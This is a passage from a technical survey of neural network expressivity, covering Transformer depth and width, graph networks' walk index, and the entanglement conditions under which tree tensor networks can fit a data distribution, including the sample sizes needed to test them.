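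Levine and colleagues use this fit to project the best depth and width for much larger models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. For a model of that size, they project an optimum of 80 layers and a width of 13,500, and for one with a trillion weights, 95 layers and a width of about 30,000. GPT-3 is nearly 300 times the size of the largest network they trained, so these projections depend heavily on the formula holding far outside the range they measured.

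### The vocabulary bottleneck

A Transformer first turns each input symbol into a vector of length d by looking it up in an embedding matrix. If the vocabulary has V symbols, the rank r of this matrix is at most V. Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, prove that the logarithm of the separation rank is then at most of the order of

$$L\cdot\min(r,d),$$

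up to logarithmic factors. The input vectors fill only r dimensions, so the polynomial has in effect r variables per position instead of d. Widening the network beyond r adds almost nothing to the bound, while adding layers still does. The number of representation functions limits the two-layer recurrent circuit in the same way.

The matching lower bound requires more than log₃ d layers, fewer than r heads and, when the input consists of symbols, an infinitely long sequence. Wies and colleagues concede that an infinite length is unrealistic and conjecture that a length proportional to rL/log₃ r is enough.

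Earlier experiments had suggested that the best ratio of depth to width for images and mathematics was ten times that for language. Wies and colleagues attribute this difference, which had looked like a property of the data, to vocabulary size. The image models read pixels from a vocabulary of 256 intensities, whereas language models usually have about 30,000 symbols. The researchers tested this explanation by training language models on the same text with different vocabularies.

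Experiments on text compared 24-layer and 48-layer networks of equal size, using vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 symbols. The smaller the vocabulary, the smaller the size at which the deeper networks overtook the shallower ones. With 500 symbols, this happened when the shallower network was about 408 wide. A smaller vocabulary also splits text into more symbols, so each training sequence contains less text. To rule this out as the cause, another experiment kept 2,000 symbols but limited the embedding matrix to rank 500, and the crossover came at a width of 504. Vocabulary alone can therefore reproduce the preference for depth that others had attributed to images. Because the experiments used only text, they do not show that the same network shape would otherwise suit both images and text.

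The bottleneck also reduces accuracy. A 12-layer network of width 680 and embedding rank 16 performed only as well as an unrestricted network with 25 percent fewer weights. Wies and colleagues infer that weights are similarly wasted in ALBERT, a language model with embedding rank 128 and width 4,096, and in ESM-1b, a protein model with a vocabulary of 33 symbols and width 1,280.

A narrow point later in the network has the same effect. T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion weights, expanded its vectors from about 1,000 numbers to 16,000 inside each attention layer and then compressed them. In networks of 30 to 70 million weights, this 16-fold expansion performed no better than a standard design with about 55 percent of the weights. A later version of T5 removed the expansion and widened the network instead.

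### Graph networks

A graph network takes as input a set of vertices joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, with a vector at each vertex. Each layer recomputes every vertex's vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours. *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices* (Razin, Verbin and Cohen, 2022) analyses networks that combine these vectors by multiplying them entry by entry.

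Each vector feeds into several neighbours, so the diagram is again a tree with repeated inputs. Vertex i's vector after the first layer appears in this tree once for every walk of L − 1 steps that starts at i, where L is the number of layers and a walk may revisit vertices or stay in place. If the vertices are divided into two groups, a first-layer vector mixes the groups only if its vertex has an edge to the other group, so each appearance of such a vector needs a cut.

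The *walk index* W of the partition is the number of walks of L − 1 steps that start at border vertices. It does for a graph network what the cheapest cut does for a tree. With width R,

$$\ln(\text{separation rank})\le (4W+1)\ln R ,$$

and for almost all weights a nearly matching lower bound holds. When the network makes a prediction for one vertex, only the walks that end there count.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a graph of two cliques, groups of 16 vertices that are all connected to each other, with a single edge between the cliques. The vertices held patches of two pictures of clothing, and the network had to decide whether both showed the same type of item. In one dataset each clique held one picture, and in the other each held half of both pictures. For three layers, the walk index of the partition between the pictures is 548 in the first case and 8,258 in the second. They trained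 three standard graph networks, which use sums or averages and ReLU instead of products:

| Network | Training accuracy, low and high walk index | Test accuracy, low and high walk index |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4%, 81.4% | 52.7%, 66.2% |
| GAT | 82.8%, 88.5% | 69.6%, 72.1% |
| GIN | 83.2%, 94.2% | 53.7%, 64.8% |

All three did better with the higher walk index, as the theory predicts, but the rank limit cannot explain the gap. The pictures show ten types of clothing, so "same type" is a sum of ten products, one for each type, and its separation rank is at most 10, far below both theoretical limits. A likelier cause is that it is hard to learn to pass a whole picture's content across one edge.

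Razin and colleagues also used the theory to develop Walk Index Sparsification, a method for deleting edges from large graphs to save computation. For each edge, the method computes what the walk index between each single vertex and the rest of the graph would be without that edge. It then deletes the edge whose removal leaves the smallest of these indices as high as possible, and repeats. A fast version counts only walks of one step, so it deletes the edge whose less connected endpoint has the most neighbours.

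This method preserved more accuracy than random deletion, a method that preserves the graph's spectrum, and a method that learns which edges to drop. The comparison used three standard datasets, including a citation graph with thousands of edges and another with more than a million. Razin and colleagues ran both the full and fast versions only on the smallest dataset, where the fast one did about as well. They left out five other datasets on which deleting every edge lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

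## When a tree network can fit a data distribution

A tree of width R cannot compute a function whose rank across a block of neighbouring features exceeds R, but whether a classification task needs such a function depends on the data. Alexander and colleagues build a tensor from the data and prove that a tree network can fit the data well only if this tensor has low entanglement across certain partitions. They also prove that low enough entanglement across those partitions guarantees a good fit.

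### The data tensor

The setting is binary classification. An input X consists of N feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, each of length M and norm at most 1, and its label y is +1 or −1. The network's score is the inner product of its coefficient tensor W with the outer product of the features,

$$h(X)=\langle W,\;x_1\otimes\cdots\otimes x_N\rangle ,$$

which means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. The network predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

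The *hinge loss* of one example is max(0, 1 − y·h(X)). It is zero if the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. If training may only use tensors W whose norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is at most some B ≤ 1, the average loss simplifies in three steps.

First, the norm of an outer product is the product of the vectors' norms, so it is at most 1 here. Second, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so every score lies between −1 and 1. The quantity 1 − y·h(X) is therefore never negative, and the maximum in the hinge loss has no effect. Third, the inner product is linear, so the average over examples can move inside it. For n examples this gives

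$$\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y^{s}h(X^{s})\big)=1-\langle W,\mathcal D\rangle,\qquad \mathcal D=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}y^{s}\;x^{s}_1\otimes\cdots\otimes x^{s}_N .$$

The loss depends on the data only through the *data tensor* 𝒟. A finite-sample bound relates 𝒟 to its population version, which averages over the whole distribution instead of a sample.

When every feature is a one-hot vector, the population data tensor is a table with one entry for each possible input. The entry equals the probability of that input occurring with label +1 minus the probability of it occurring with label −1, so its sign is the best possible prediction for that input. For other features, using 𝒟 itself as the network's tensor gives a prediction based on a weighted sum of the training labels. The weight of each label is the product of the inner products between that example's feature vectors and those of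 the new input.

### Suboptimality

Multiplying one node of a tree by a number multiplies the whole tensor W by that number, so the network can always use the full norm B. What remains is the direction of W. For two tensors of norm 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their inner product, and the loss becomes

$$1-B\|\mathcal D\|+\tfrac12 B\|\mathcal D\|\cdot\left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|}-\frac{\mathcal D}{\|\mathcal D\|}\right\|^2 .$$

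The first two terms are the lowest loss that any tensor of norm B could reach. Only the last term depends on the architecture. Alexander and colleagues therefore define a tree's *suboptimality in achievable accuracy* as the smallest distance between the normalized tensors,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}=\min_{W}\left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|}-\frac{\mathcal D}{\|\mathcal D\|}\right\| ,$$

where W ranges over all tensors that the tree can represent. A tree with suboptimality s gives up a fraction s²/2 of the possible reduction in loss, so 0.1 costs half a percent and 0.5 costs 12.5 percent.

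Despite its name, this quantity describes the loss under a tight norm bound, not the share of correct predictions. For example, if 128 binary features are uniformly distributed and each input has a fixed label, ‖𝒟‖ is 2⁻⁶⁴, so the best possible loss under the bound is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, almost the same as that of a network that always outputs 0. Real training allows much larger scores, and a network whose scores have the right signs makes no errors, however far its tensor is from 𝒟.

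In *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) added up the outer products of all MNIST training images of one handwritten digit. This sum is the data tensor of a single class without the label signs, and they expected that a matrix product state trained as a classifier might learn something close to it. They calculated the sum's entanglement between the top and bottom halves of the image and found that the singular values for the digit 3 were nearly equal, so no small set of them dominates. Miles Stoudenmire and David Schwab's matrix product state has a single edge of width 120 between the two halves, so it cannot represent the sum even approximately, but it still classified 99.03 percent of test images correctly.

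The spectrum is flat because different embedded images are almost orthogonal, so each image adds its own singular value of about the same size. They are almost orthogonal because their inner product is a product of hundreds of factors, most of them at most 1 and many well below it. Martyn and colleagues conclude that the trained chain holds a tensor very different from the data tensor and much less entangled. They also trained classifiers whose tensors have no entanglement between separate 2-by-2 blocks of pixels. These reached 99.97 percent accuracy on the training images, though they overfitted and did worse on new ones. High entanglement in the data tensor therefore rules out a close match to that tensor, but not accurate classification.

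### Canonical partitions

The theorem concerns the binary tree of width R with N = 2^L features at its leaves. Its canonical partitions separate the features below one node from all the others. For eight features they are:

| Block on one side | Canonical partitions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}, each against the other seven | 8 |
| Two features | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, each against the other six | 4 |
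| Four features | {1,2,3,4} against {5,6,7,8} | 1 |

There are 2N − 3 canonical partitions of N features. With eight features, that is 13 of the 127 ways to split them into two groups. The partition that separates {2,3} from the other features is not canonical, because features 2 and 3 belong to different pairs in the tree.

The convolutional arithmetic circuit is a special case of this tree, so any limit on the tree also applies to the circuit. Conversely, a circuit without weight sharing can represent any tree of width R if each hidden layer has R² channels, one for every pair of indices that a node combines. The guarantee of a good fit therefore carries over to circuits with this extra width, but not to true convolutions, whose positions share weights.

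### A good fit requires low entanglement

Theorem 1 applies to any target tensor A. Suppose a tree of width R represents a tensor W with ‖W − A‖ ≤ ε, where ε is at most a quarter of ‖A‖. Then, for every canonical partition with block K,

$$QE(A;K)\;\le\;\ln R+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\|A\|}\ln D_K+2\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\|A\|}} .$$

D_K is the smaller of the matricization's row and column counts. For features of length M, it equals M raised to the size of the smaller group. When ε is 0, the inequality reduces to the usual bound of ln R.

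The proof first uses the minimum-cut bound of Levine and colleagues to show that the entanglement of W across a canonical partition is at most ln R. It then shows that A cannot have much more entanglement, because A is close to W.

1. Scaling both tensors to norm 1 at most doubles the relative error, so the distance between them is at most δ = 2ε/‖A‖.
2. The singular values of two matrices differ no more than the matrices do. The sum of the squared differences between matching singular values is at most δ².
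3. For the two distributions of squared singular values, half the sum of the absolute differences is at most δ.
4. The Fannes–Audenaert inequality, a standard result in quantum information theory, limits how much the entropies of two such distributions can differ. For D_K outcomes and δ at most ½, the difference is at most δ ln D_K plus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The coin's entropy is below 2√δ.

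Entropy can change as fast as the term with ln D_K allows. Take a matrix with 99 percent of its squared norm in one column-times-row product and the remaining 1 percent spread evenly over 2⁶⁴ − 1 others. A rank-1 matrix can approximate it with an error of a tenth of its norm, yet the original matrix has an entanglement of 0.5, mostly from components too weak to matter for the fit.

With 128 binary features, a width of 4,000 and a relative error of 0.1, the condition allows an entanglement of up to 18.1 between the two halves of the features. The largest possible value is 44.4. Small blocks always satisfy the condition. For example, a block of 11 binary features has at most 2,048 combinations of values, so its entanglement cannot exceed ln 4,000.

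The condition would mean little if most tensors satisfied it. Theorem 1 therefore also asserts that some tensors have an entanglement that grows in proportion to the size of the smaller group, across all canonical partitions at once. The proof draws on physics. In 1993 Page, in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, studied random quantum states as matrices with a rows and b columns, where a ≤ b. He found that the average entropy is about

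$$\ln a-\frac{a}{2b}$$

when a is large, which is at most half a unit below the maximum of ln a. Page also conjectured an exact formula, and Sen proved it in a letter with the same title.

Both physicists averaged over complex matrices, but data tensors are real. The conclusion still holds for real matrices, with a slightly larger loss. For a random real matrix, the squares of the scaled squared singular values add up to (a + b + 1)/(ab + 2) on average, and the average entropy is at least minus the logarithm of this number. The average loss is therefore at most 0.73. For 128 binary features, the average losses over all 253 canonical partitions add up to about 0.69, because only the split into halves contributes noticeably. At least one real tensor has a total loss no larger than this average, so its entanglement is within 0.7 of the maximum across every canonical partition. A tree would need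 a width of at least 5 × 10¹⁴ to fit this tensor with a relative error of 0.1.

### Low entanglement is enough

Theorem 2 gives the converse. If, for every canonical partition,

$$QE(A;K)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{(2N-3)\,\|A\|^2}\,\ln R ,$$

then some tree of width R represents a tensor W with ‖W − A‖ ≤ ε.

The first step turns entanglement into a statement about how well a matrix of rank R can approximate each matricization. List the scaled squared singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … in order. They add up to 1, so every value after the R-th is below 1/R, and its negative logarithm is above ln R. The entanglement is the sum of the terms −ρ_d ln ρ_d, so the values after the R-th add at least ln R times their total to it. Their total is therefore at most

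$$\frac{QE(A;K)}{\ln R} .$$

If the entanglement is 0.5, at most 7 percent of the squared size lies outside the first 1,000 singular values. Under the theorem's assumption, truncating each matricization to rank R introduces a squared error of at most ε²/(2N − 3).

This gives a separate approximation for every partition, and the second step combines them into one tensor. For each block, it projects the tensor onto the span of the top R singular vectors on the block's side. The projections start with the two halves of the features and continue down the tree to single features. A projection on a small block acts only within the larger blocks that contain it, so it cannot raise their ranks again. Working from the bottom up could undo earlier truncations.

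The total squared error is at most the sum of the individual losses. The last projection removes a part of A that is perpendicular to everything it keeps, so the squared errors from the two parts add. Projecting both A and the earlier approximation cannot increase the distance between them, because a projection never lengthens a vector. Repeating the argument for each earlier projection gives 2N − 3 losses, counting the partition shared by the two halves once. Their sum is at most ε², as the theorem requires.

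The third step is to write the result as a tree. For every block, the columns of the truncated matricization span a space with at most R dimensions. Any vector in a block's space is a combination of products of vectors from the spaces for its two halves. The coefficients of these combinations form an R-by-R-by-R array, which is the node above the two halves. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* uses this relation between a block and its halves to define the format.

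This construction, the hierarchical singular value decomposition, is a standard tool for compressing tensors. *Iterative thresholding low-rank time integration for high-dimensional problems* (2026) uses the same sum of squared discarded singular values to compress a tensor to a chosen accuracy while solving equations. The construction does not generally find the tree network closest to the target. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) notes that finding the closest one is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. It also notes that, for N features, the truncated tree can be up to √(2N − 3) times as far from the target as the closest one, a factor of about 16 for 128 features. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open problems from a workshop, reports no known efficient algorithm with a generally better guarantee.

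### The condition for a dataset

Corollary 1 applies both theorems to the data tensor. For any ε up to ¼, if some canonical partition has

$$QE(\mathcal D;K)>\ln R+2\varepsilon\ln D_K+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

then the suboptimality of the tree is greater than ε. If instead every canonical partition has

$$QE(\mathcal D;K)\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8N-12}\ln R ,$$

then the suboptimality is at most ε. The denominator is four times 2N − 3. Theorem 2 gives a tensor close to the normalized data tensor, and scaling that tensor to norm 1 can double its distance, so the proof aims for an error of ε/2.

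Both thresholds depend on the logarithm of the width, but they are far apart, and the tree may or may not be able to fit a dataset that falls between them. Neither threshold depends on the training algorithm, so the corollary concerns only whether there are weights that fit the data well.

Most earlier theory about which data suit a network gave sufficient conditions. A typical result was a proof that a network succeeds when the data have a certain property, such as a hierarchical structure. Data without that property might suit the network just as well. Alexander and colleagues add a necessary condition on the same quantity, entanglement, and prove that a dataset with too much of it has no close fit.

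Convy, Huggins and colleagues had already derived a necessary condition of this kind in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2021). They considered tensor networks that classify by computing probabilities, with inputs encoded as orthogonal vectors, and proved that the mutual information between two groups of features is a lower bound on the entanglement that the network needs between them. This result cannot replace Corollary 1, because mutual information is not a lower bound on the entanglement of the data tensor. For example, when every label is +1, the biased coin and its copy have a mutual information of 0.33 but an entanglement of 0.07. Convy and colleagues also gave no guarantee that low mutual information is enough for a network to fit the data.

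### The four features as a dataset

The four binary features become a classification task if all 16 inputs are equally likely and the label is +1 when feature 1 equals feature 2 and feature 3 equals feature 4, and −1 otherwise. Across {1,2} and {3,4}, the data tensor before and after swapping features 2 and 3 is

$$\frac1{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1&1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1&-1\\-1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&-1\\-1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

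The matrix for the original order has two equal singular values, so its entanglement is ln 2, or 0.69. This is higher than the entanglement of 0 for the table of zeros and ones across the same split, because the data tensor also contains the negative examples, which add a second product. After the swap, the matrix has four equal singular values, so its entanglement is ln 4, or 1.39. The other four canonical partitions each separate a single feature from the rest, and their entanglement is ln 2 in both orders.

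In the original order every canonical rank is 2, so a tree of width 2 represents the data tensor exactly and its suboptimality is 0. Corollary 1 does not establish this, since for width 2 its sufficient condition would require an entanglement of at most (ε²/20) ln 2.

After the swap, a tree of width 2 can keep only two of the four equal singular values, and its suboptimality is 0.77. Corollary 1 correctly reports a bad fit but only guarantees a suboptimality above 0.04. Accuracy improves faster than the fit as the tree gets wider:

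| Width, after the swap | Suboptimality | Inputs that one of the closest trees labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 of 16 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 14 of 16 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 16 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 of 16 |

The tree of width 1 labels every input −1, and no tree of width 2 labels all 16 inputs correctly. The tree of width 3 labels them all correctly, although its normalized tensor is a distance of 0.5 from the data tensor. The missing singular value changes the size of the scores but not their signs. Correct labels therefore require width 3, which is less than an exact match requires.

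### Independence given the label

Statistical independence makes entanglement easier to interpret. Alexander and colleagues prove that if two groups of features are independent given the label, the entanglement between them in the population data tensor is at most ln 2.

The proof takes one line. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities of the two labels, a₊ and a₋ the average outer products of the features in the first group for each label, and b₊ and b₋ the same averages for the second group. Independence given the label means that the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

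$$\mathcal D=p_+\,a_+\otimes b_+\;-\;p_-\,a_-\otimes b_- .$$

This is a sum of two products, so the matricization has rank at most 2. If the first group is also independent of the label, a₊ and a₋ are equal, the two terms combine into a single product, and the entanglement is 0. If both groups are independent of the label and the labels are balanced, there is nothing to learn. The two terms cancel, so the data tensor is zero and its entanglement is undefined.

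If all features are independent given the label, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes, every canonical partition has rank at most 2 and a tree of width 2 matches the data tensor exactly. Now suppose that two groups of features are independent only once we know which of q hidden categories an example belongs to, such as a digit together with its writing style, and that each category has a fixed label. The data tensor is then a sum of q products, one per category, and the entanglement between the groups is at most ln q. A width of R is therefore enough for a partition if its two sides depend on each other only through at most R categories.

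High entanglement, on the other hand, may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose the left half of the input contains 20 fair coin flips, the right half contains an exact copy of them, and the label depends only on one other bit in the left half. The entanglement between the halves is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9, and matching the data tensor exactly requires a width of about a million. But a tree of width 1 that uses only that other bit labels every input correctly. The data tensor includes every dependence between features, whether or not a classifier needs it, so the entanglement condition can be much stricter than classification requires.

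### Images

For an image, Alexander and colleagues arrange the features in a square grid whose side is a power of 2. Each node of the tree joins four neighbouring squares instead of two neighbouring stretches, and each canonical partition separates one of these squares from the rest of the image. An 8-by-8 grid has 84 canonical partitions, one for each of its 64 single positions, 16 two-by-two squares and four quadrants. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,364.

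Both proofs still hold, because each block is still connected to the rest of the tree by a single edge and the construction still truncates once per block. The split into top and bottom halves is not canonical, because separating two quadrants from the other two cuts two edges. A tree of width R can therefore support an entanglement of up to 2 ln R across this split.

The condition applies only to squares aligned with the tree. A 2-by-2 square in the middle of the image touches all four quadrants, so the condition does not directly limit its entanglement with its surroundings. Shuffling the pixels preserves the information in the image but changes which pixels share a square, so it can raise or lower the entanglement that the tree must match. Alexander and colleagues shuffled pixels in this way to test the theory on real datasets.

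## How much the entanglement condition settles

According to Alexander and colleagues, a tree network can predict accurately over a data distribution "if and only if" the data have low entanglement under the canonical partitions. However, "low" means something different in each direction of Corollary 1, and "accurately" refers to a loss function rather than to the share of correct labels.

### Two thresholds, far apart

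Alexander and colleagues give no worked example of their thresholds, but the arithmetic is short. Take 1,024 binary features, a tree of width 1,024 and a suboptimality of ε = 0.1. For the split into two halves, the corollary guarantees a bad fit if the entanglement exceeds

$$\ln 1024+0.2\cdot 512\ln 2+2\sqrt{0.2}=6.9+71.0+0.9=78.8 .$$

It guarantees a good fit if the entanglement across every canonical partition is at most

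$$\frac{0.01}{8\cdot 1024-12}\,\ln 1024=8.5\times10^{-6}.$$

The largest possible entanglement between the halves is 354.9. The thresholds differ by a factor of about nine million, and the corollary does not settle any case between them.

Many simple distributions fall in this range. Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability 0.6 when the label is +1 and 0.4 when it is −1, independently of the other features given the label. A tree of width 2 represents the data tensor exactly, as it does whenever the features are independent given the label. Yet the tensor's entanglement is 0.69 between the halves and 0.16 between a single feature and the rest, so it is at least 19,000 times the second threshold.

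Three variants of the earlier example with copied coin flips show that entanglement is only weakly related to how well the network fits the data. In each, the right half of the input copies the flips in the left half, and the label depends only on one other fair bit in the left half.

| Data | Entanglement between the halves | Suboptimality at width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Features independent given the label | 0.69 | 0 |
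| 10 coin flips and their copy | 6.9 | 0 |
| 20 coin flips and their copy | 13.9 | at least 1.39 |
| 14 coin flips and their copy, but 7 percent of examples share one fixed pattern instead | 0.16 | at least 0.10 |

The corollary cannot classify any of the four at ε = 0.1. In the third row, the fit is almost as bad as a fit can be, since two perpendicular tensors of norm 1 are only 1.41 apart. The corollary does detect a problem there, but it guarantees only a suboptimality above 0.009. The last row has the lowest entanglement, yet its fit is worse than in the first two rows. The shared pattern makes up about 99 percent of the data tensor's squared norm, which keeps the entropy low. The rest is spread over 16,384 equal singular values, and the tree can keep only about a thousand of them.

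### What entropy cannot determine

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge the gap and prove that part of it is unavoidable. They show that any guarantee using only a tensor's norm and its entanglement across the canonical partitions must have a threshold that shrinks to zero as the permitted error does.

Suppose instead that the threshold stayed above some positive number c. An outer product of vectors has zero entanglement, and adding a small enough multiple of a tensor with full rank across every canonical partition keeps the entanglement below c. The guarantee would then apply to the sum for every error, however small, so trees of width R would come arbitrarily close to the sum. But matrices of rank at most R never converge to a matrix of higher rank, and the sum has nearly full rank across every canonical partition.

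The argument covers only the limit of zero error, but the last row of the table gives a figure for an error of 0.1. An entanglement of 0.16 is compatible with a suboptimality of 0.1 there, so any condition that guarantees a closer fit must require an entanglement below 0.16. Errors also add up over separate parts of the input, which lowers this limit. If the 1,024 features form 32 independent blocks, each built like the last row but with a smaller error, the overall suboptimality is still 0.1 when no canonical partition has an entanglement above about 0.006. A better proof might therefore raise the lower threshold from 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, but not beyond about 0.006.

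A better proof could also lower the upper threshold of 78.8. If the suboptimality is at most 0.1, the largest 1,024 singular values hold at least 99 percent of the squared size. The entanglement between the halves is then at most about 0.99 · ln 1,024 + 0.01 · 354.9 + 0.06 = 10.5, where 0.06 is the entropy of the 99-to-1 split. Any higher value rules out such a fit. Values from 0.006 to 10.5 would remain undecided because the condition uses entropy.

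Physicists had found the same problem with chains. In *Entropy scaling and simulability by Matrix Product States* (2007), Schuch, Wolf and colleagues constructed a family of quantum states whose entanglement never exceeds 4 bits, however long the chain, but which a chain can approximate only if its width grows exponentially. Each state is a product of many blocks, and the small errors in approximating each block add up. The paper also proves, using the same entropy inequality as Theorem 1, that no efficient approximation exists when entanglement grows in proportion to the chain's length.

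Schuch and colleagues also considered the Rényi entropies,

$$S_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_d\rho_d^{\alpha},$$

which approach the usual entropy as α approaches 1. For α below 1, they give more weight to small singular values. If such an entropy grows at most logarithmically with the length of the chain, a chain of moderate width can approximate the state. Even this condition is not necessary, because some states with rapidly growing Rényi entropies are easy to approximate.

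Bounds based directly on the singular values after the R-th narrow the gap. For each canonical partition, let τ be their share of the tensor's squared norm. For a tensor of norm 1, any tree of width R has an error of at least the square root of the largest τ, and the truncation behind Theorem 2 gives a tree with an error of at most the square root of the sum of all the τ's. For 1,024 features, these bounds differ by a factor of at most 45. Alexander and colleagues note that if these trailing singular values are small, the fit is guaranteed even when the entanglement is of order ln R. The second row of the table is an example.

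This check takes no extra work in practice, because the algorithm that Alexander and colleagues use to measure entanglement computes the singular values first and then their entropy.

### A poor fit with perfect labels

Even an exact measure of fit would not determine how many labels a network gets right. The norm bound makes the loss linear, so a correct score of 0.9 lowers the loss more than a correct score of 0.1.

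The swapped four-feature task already separated fit from accuracy, and an example that is not in Alexander and colleagues' paper makes the separation as large as one likes. Take two features with K possible values each. The label is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, both labels are equally likely, and all inputs with the same label are equally likely. With one-hot features the data tensor is the matrix

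$$\mathcal D=\frac{1}{2(K-1)}\Big(I-\frac1K J\Big),$$

where I is the identity and J is the matrix of ones. It has K − 1 equal singular values, so its entanglement is ln(K − 1). For K = 1,001 this is 6.9, and a network of width 3 has a suboptimality of 1.37.

A matrix of rank 3 nevertheless labels every input correctly:

$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12-(i-j)^2=\big(\tfrac12-i^2\big)\cdot 1+2i\cdot j-1\cdot j^2 .$$

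The score is ½ when i equals j and −½ or lower when they differ. It is a sum of three products, each a function of i times a function of j. So width 3 is enough for perfect accuracy at every K, while the width needed to match the data tensor grows in proportion to K.

The relevant quantity for accuracy is the *sign rank*. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) defines the sign rank of a table of +1s and −1s as the lowest rank of any real matrix whose entries have those signs. If a table gives the label for every combination of values of the two groups in a canonical partition, a tree needs a width of at least the table's sign rank to get every label right.

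The equality table has a low sign rank because its VC dimension is 1. The *VC dimension* of a set of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Here the rows are the classifiers and the columns are the inputs. No row has two +1s, so the rows cannot label even two columns in every way. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) restates the known result that every table of VC dimension 1 has a sign rank of at most 3. But an n × n table of VC dimension 2 can have a sign rank of the order of √n/log n, so some simple-looking labels need a wide network.

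Width 3 gives only a tiny margin. When W is scaled to norm 1 and K = 1,001, every equal pair scores only about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. Raising that score to 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero, would require W to have a norm of about 5 × 10⁸, but the theorem allows at most 1.

A little more width makes the margin much larger. Suppose each of the 1,001 values gets a random string of 120 signs, and a pair's score is the average of the sign-by-sign products of its two strings, minus ¾. Equal pairs then score ¼, and for most choices of the strings, all unequal pairs score −¼ or lower. The matrix of scores has rank at most 121.

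| Matrix, scaled to norm 1 | Width | Smallest score, ignoring its sign | Share of the possible reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ − (i − j)² | 3 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2% |
| Random strings | 121 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 4% |
| Data tensor | 1,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

All three matrices label every input correctly, but the first two are nearly worthless by the theorem's standard. This is true even though the second's smallest score is ten times the data tensor's.

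*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) includes a related limit for search systems that score a document by the inner product of two vectors. To pick out any k of n documents with margin m, the vectors need at least

$$\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/m)}$$

dimensions. Equality is the case k = 1, where a fixed margin requires a dimension that grows with the logarithm of n. The data tensor's rank grows in proportion to n, which is again a far stricter requirement.

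### How many examples the test needs

Nobody knows the population data tensor of a real dataset, so Alexander and colleagues compute entanglement from the training examples. Their finite-sample bound guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the normalized data tensors of the sample and the population are at most γ apart if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{32\ln(2/\delta)}{\|\mathcal D\|^2\gamma^2}.$$

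The paper states the bound with 2 in place of 32, but the inequality it cites gives 32 when applied as in the proof. The dependence on the norm is the same either way. For the equality task with K = 1,001, a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 95 percent, the bound gives a sample size of 47 million, though there are only about a million possible inputs.

The squared norm in the denominator is an average over two examples drawn independently:

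$$\|\mathcal D\|^2=\mathbb E\Big[y\,y'\prod_{n=1}^{N}\langle x_n,x'_n\rangle\Big].$$

This product can shrink exponentially with the number of features. For N uniformly distributed binary features with a fixed label for each input, ‖𝒟‖² is 2⁻ᴺ, so the bound requires more than 2ᴺ examples.

A tighter proof would not remove the exponential sample size in this case. If a sample contains n different inputs, the inner product of the two normalized tensors is √(n/2ᴺ). With N = 30 features and n = one million, it is about 0.03, so the tensors are almost perpendicular. To bring them within 0.1 of each other, the sample must contain 99 percent of all possible inputs.

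‖𝒟‖² can be much larger for real-valued features if their vectors are similar across examples. With 4,096 features, it can reach 0.017 if the inner product between different examples' vectors is 0.999 at every position, but only about 10⁻¹⁸ if the inner product is 0.99. How a researcher encodes each feature as a vector therefore strongly affects whether a sample can reveal the population's entanglement.

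A small sample also limits the measured entanglement. The data tensor of n examples is a sum of n outer products, so its entanglement is at most ln n across any partition. The time needed to compute the entanglement grows with n³, and Alexander and colleagues used batches of 500 examples for their audio data. Their measured entanglement therefore could not exceed 6.2, even if the population's was in the hundreds. Since ln 1,000 is 6.9, no batch of 500 examples can violate the necessary condition for a network of width 1,000.

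Learning a classifier requires far fewer examples than estimating the data tensor. Khavari and Rabusseau (2021), in *Lower and Upper Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Tensor Network Models*, bound the VC dimension of classifiers built from any tensor network by the network's number of parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, and prove that the bound is tight up to such a factor for chains. The number of examples needed for training accuracy to reliably predict test accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. A tree of width 10 over 1,024 binary features has about a million parameters, whereas estimating the data tensor of uniform features would take about 10³⁰⁸ examples. A sample can be large enough to train the network but far too small to test whether the data meet the entanglement condition.

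### What a good fit leaves out

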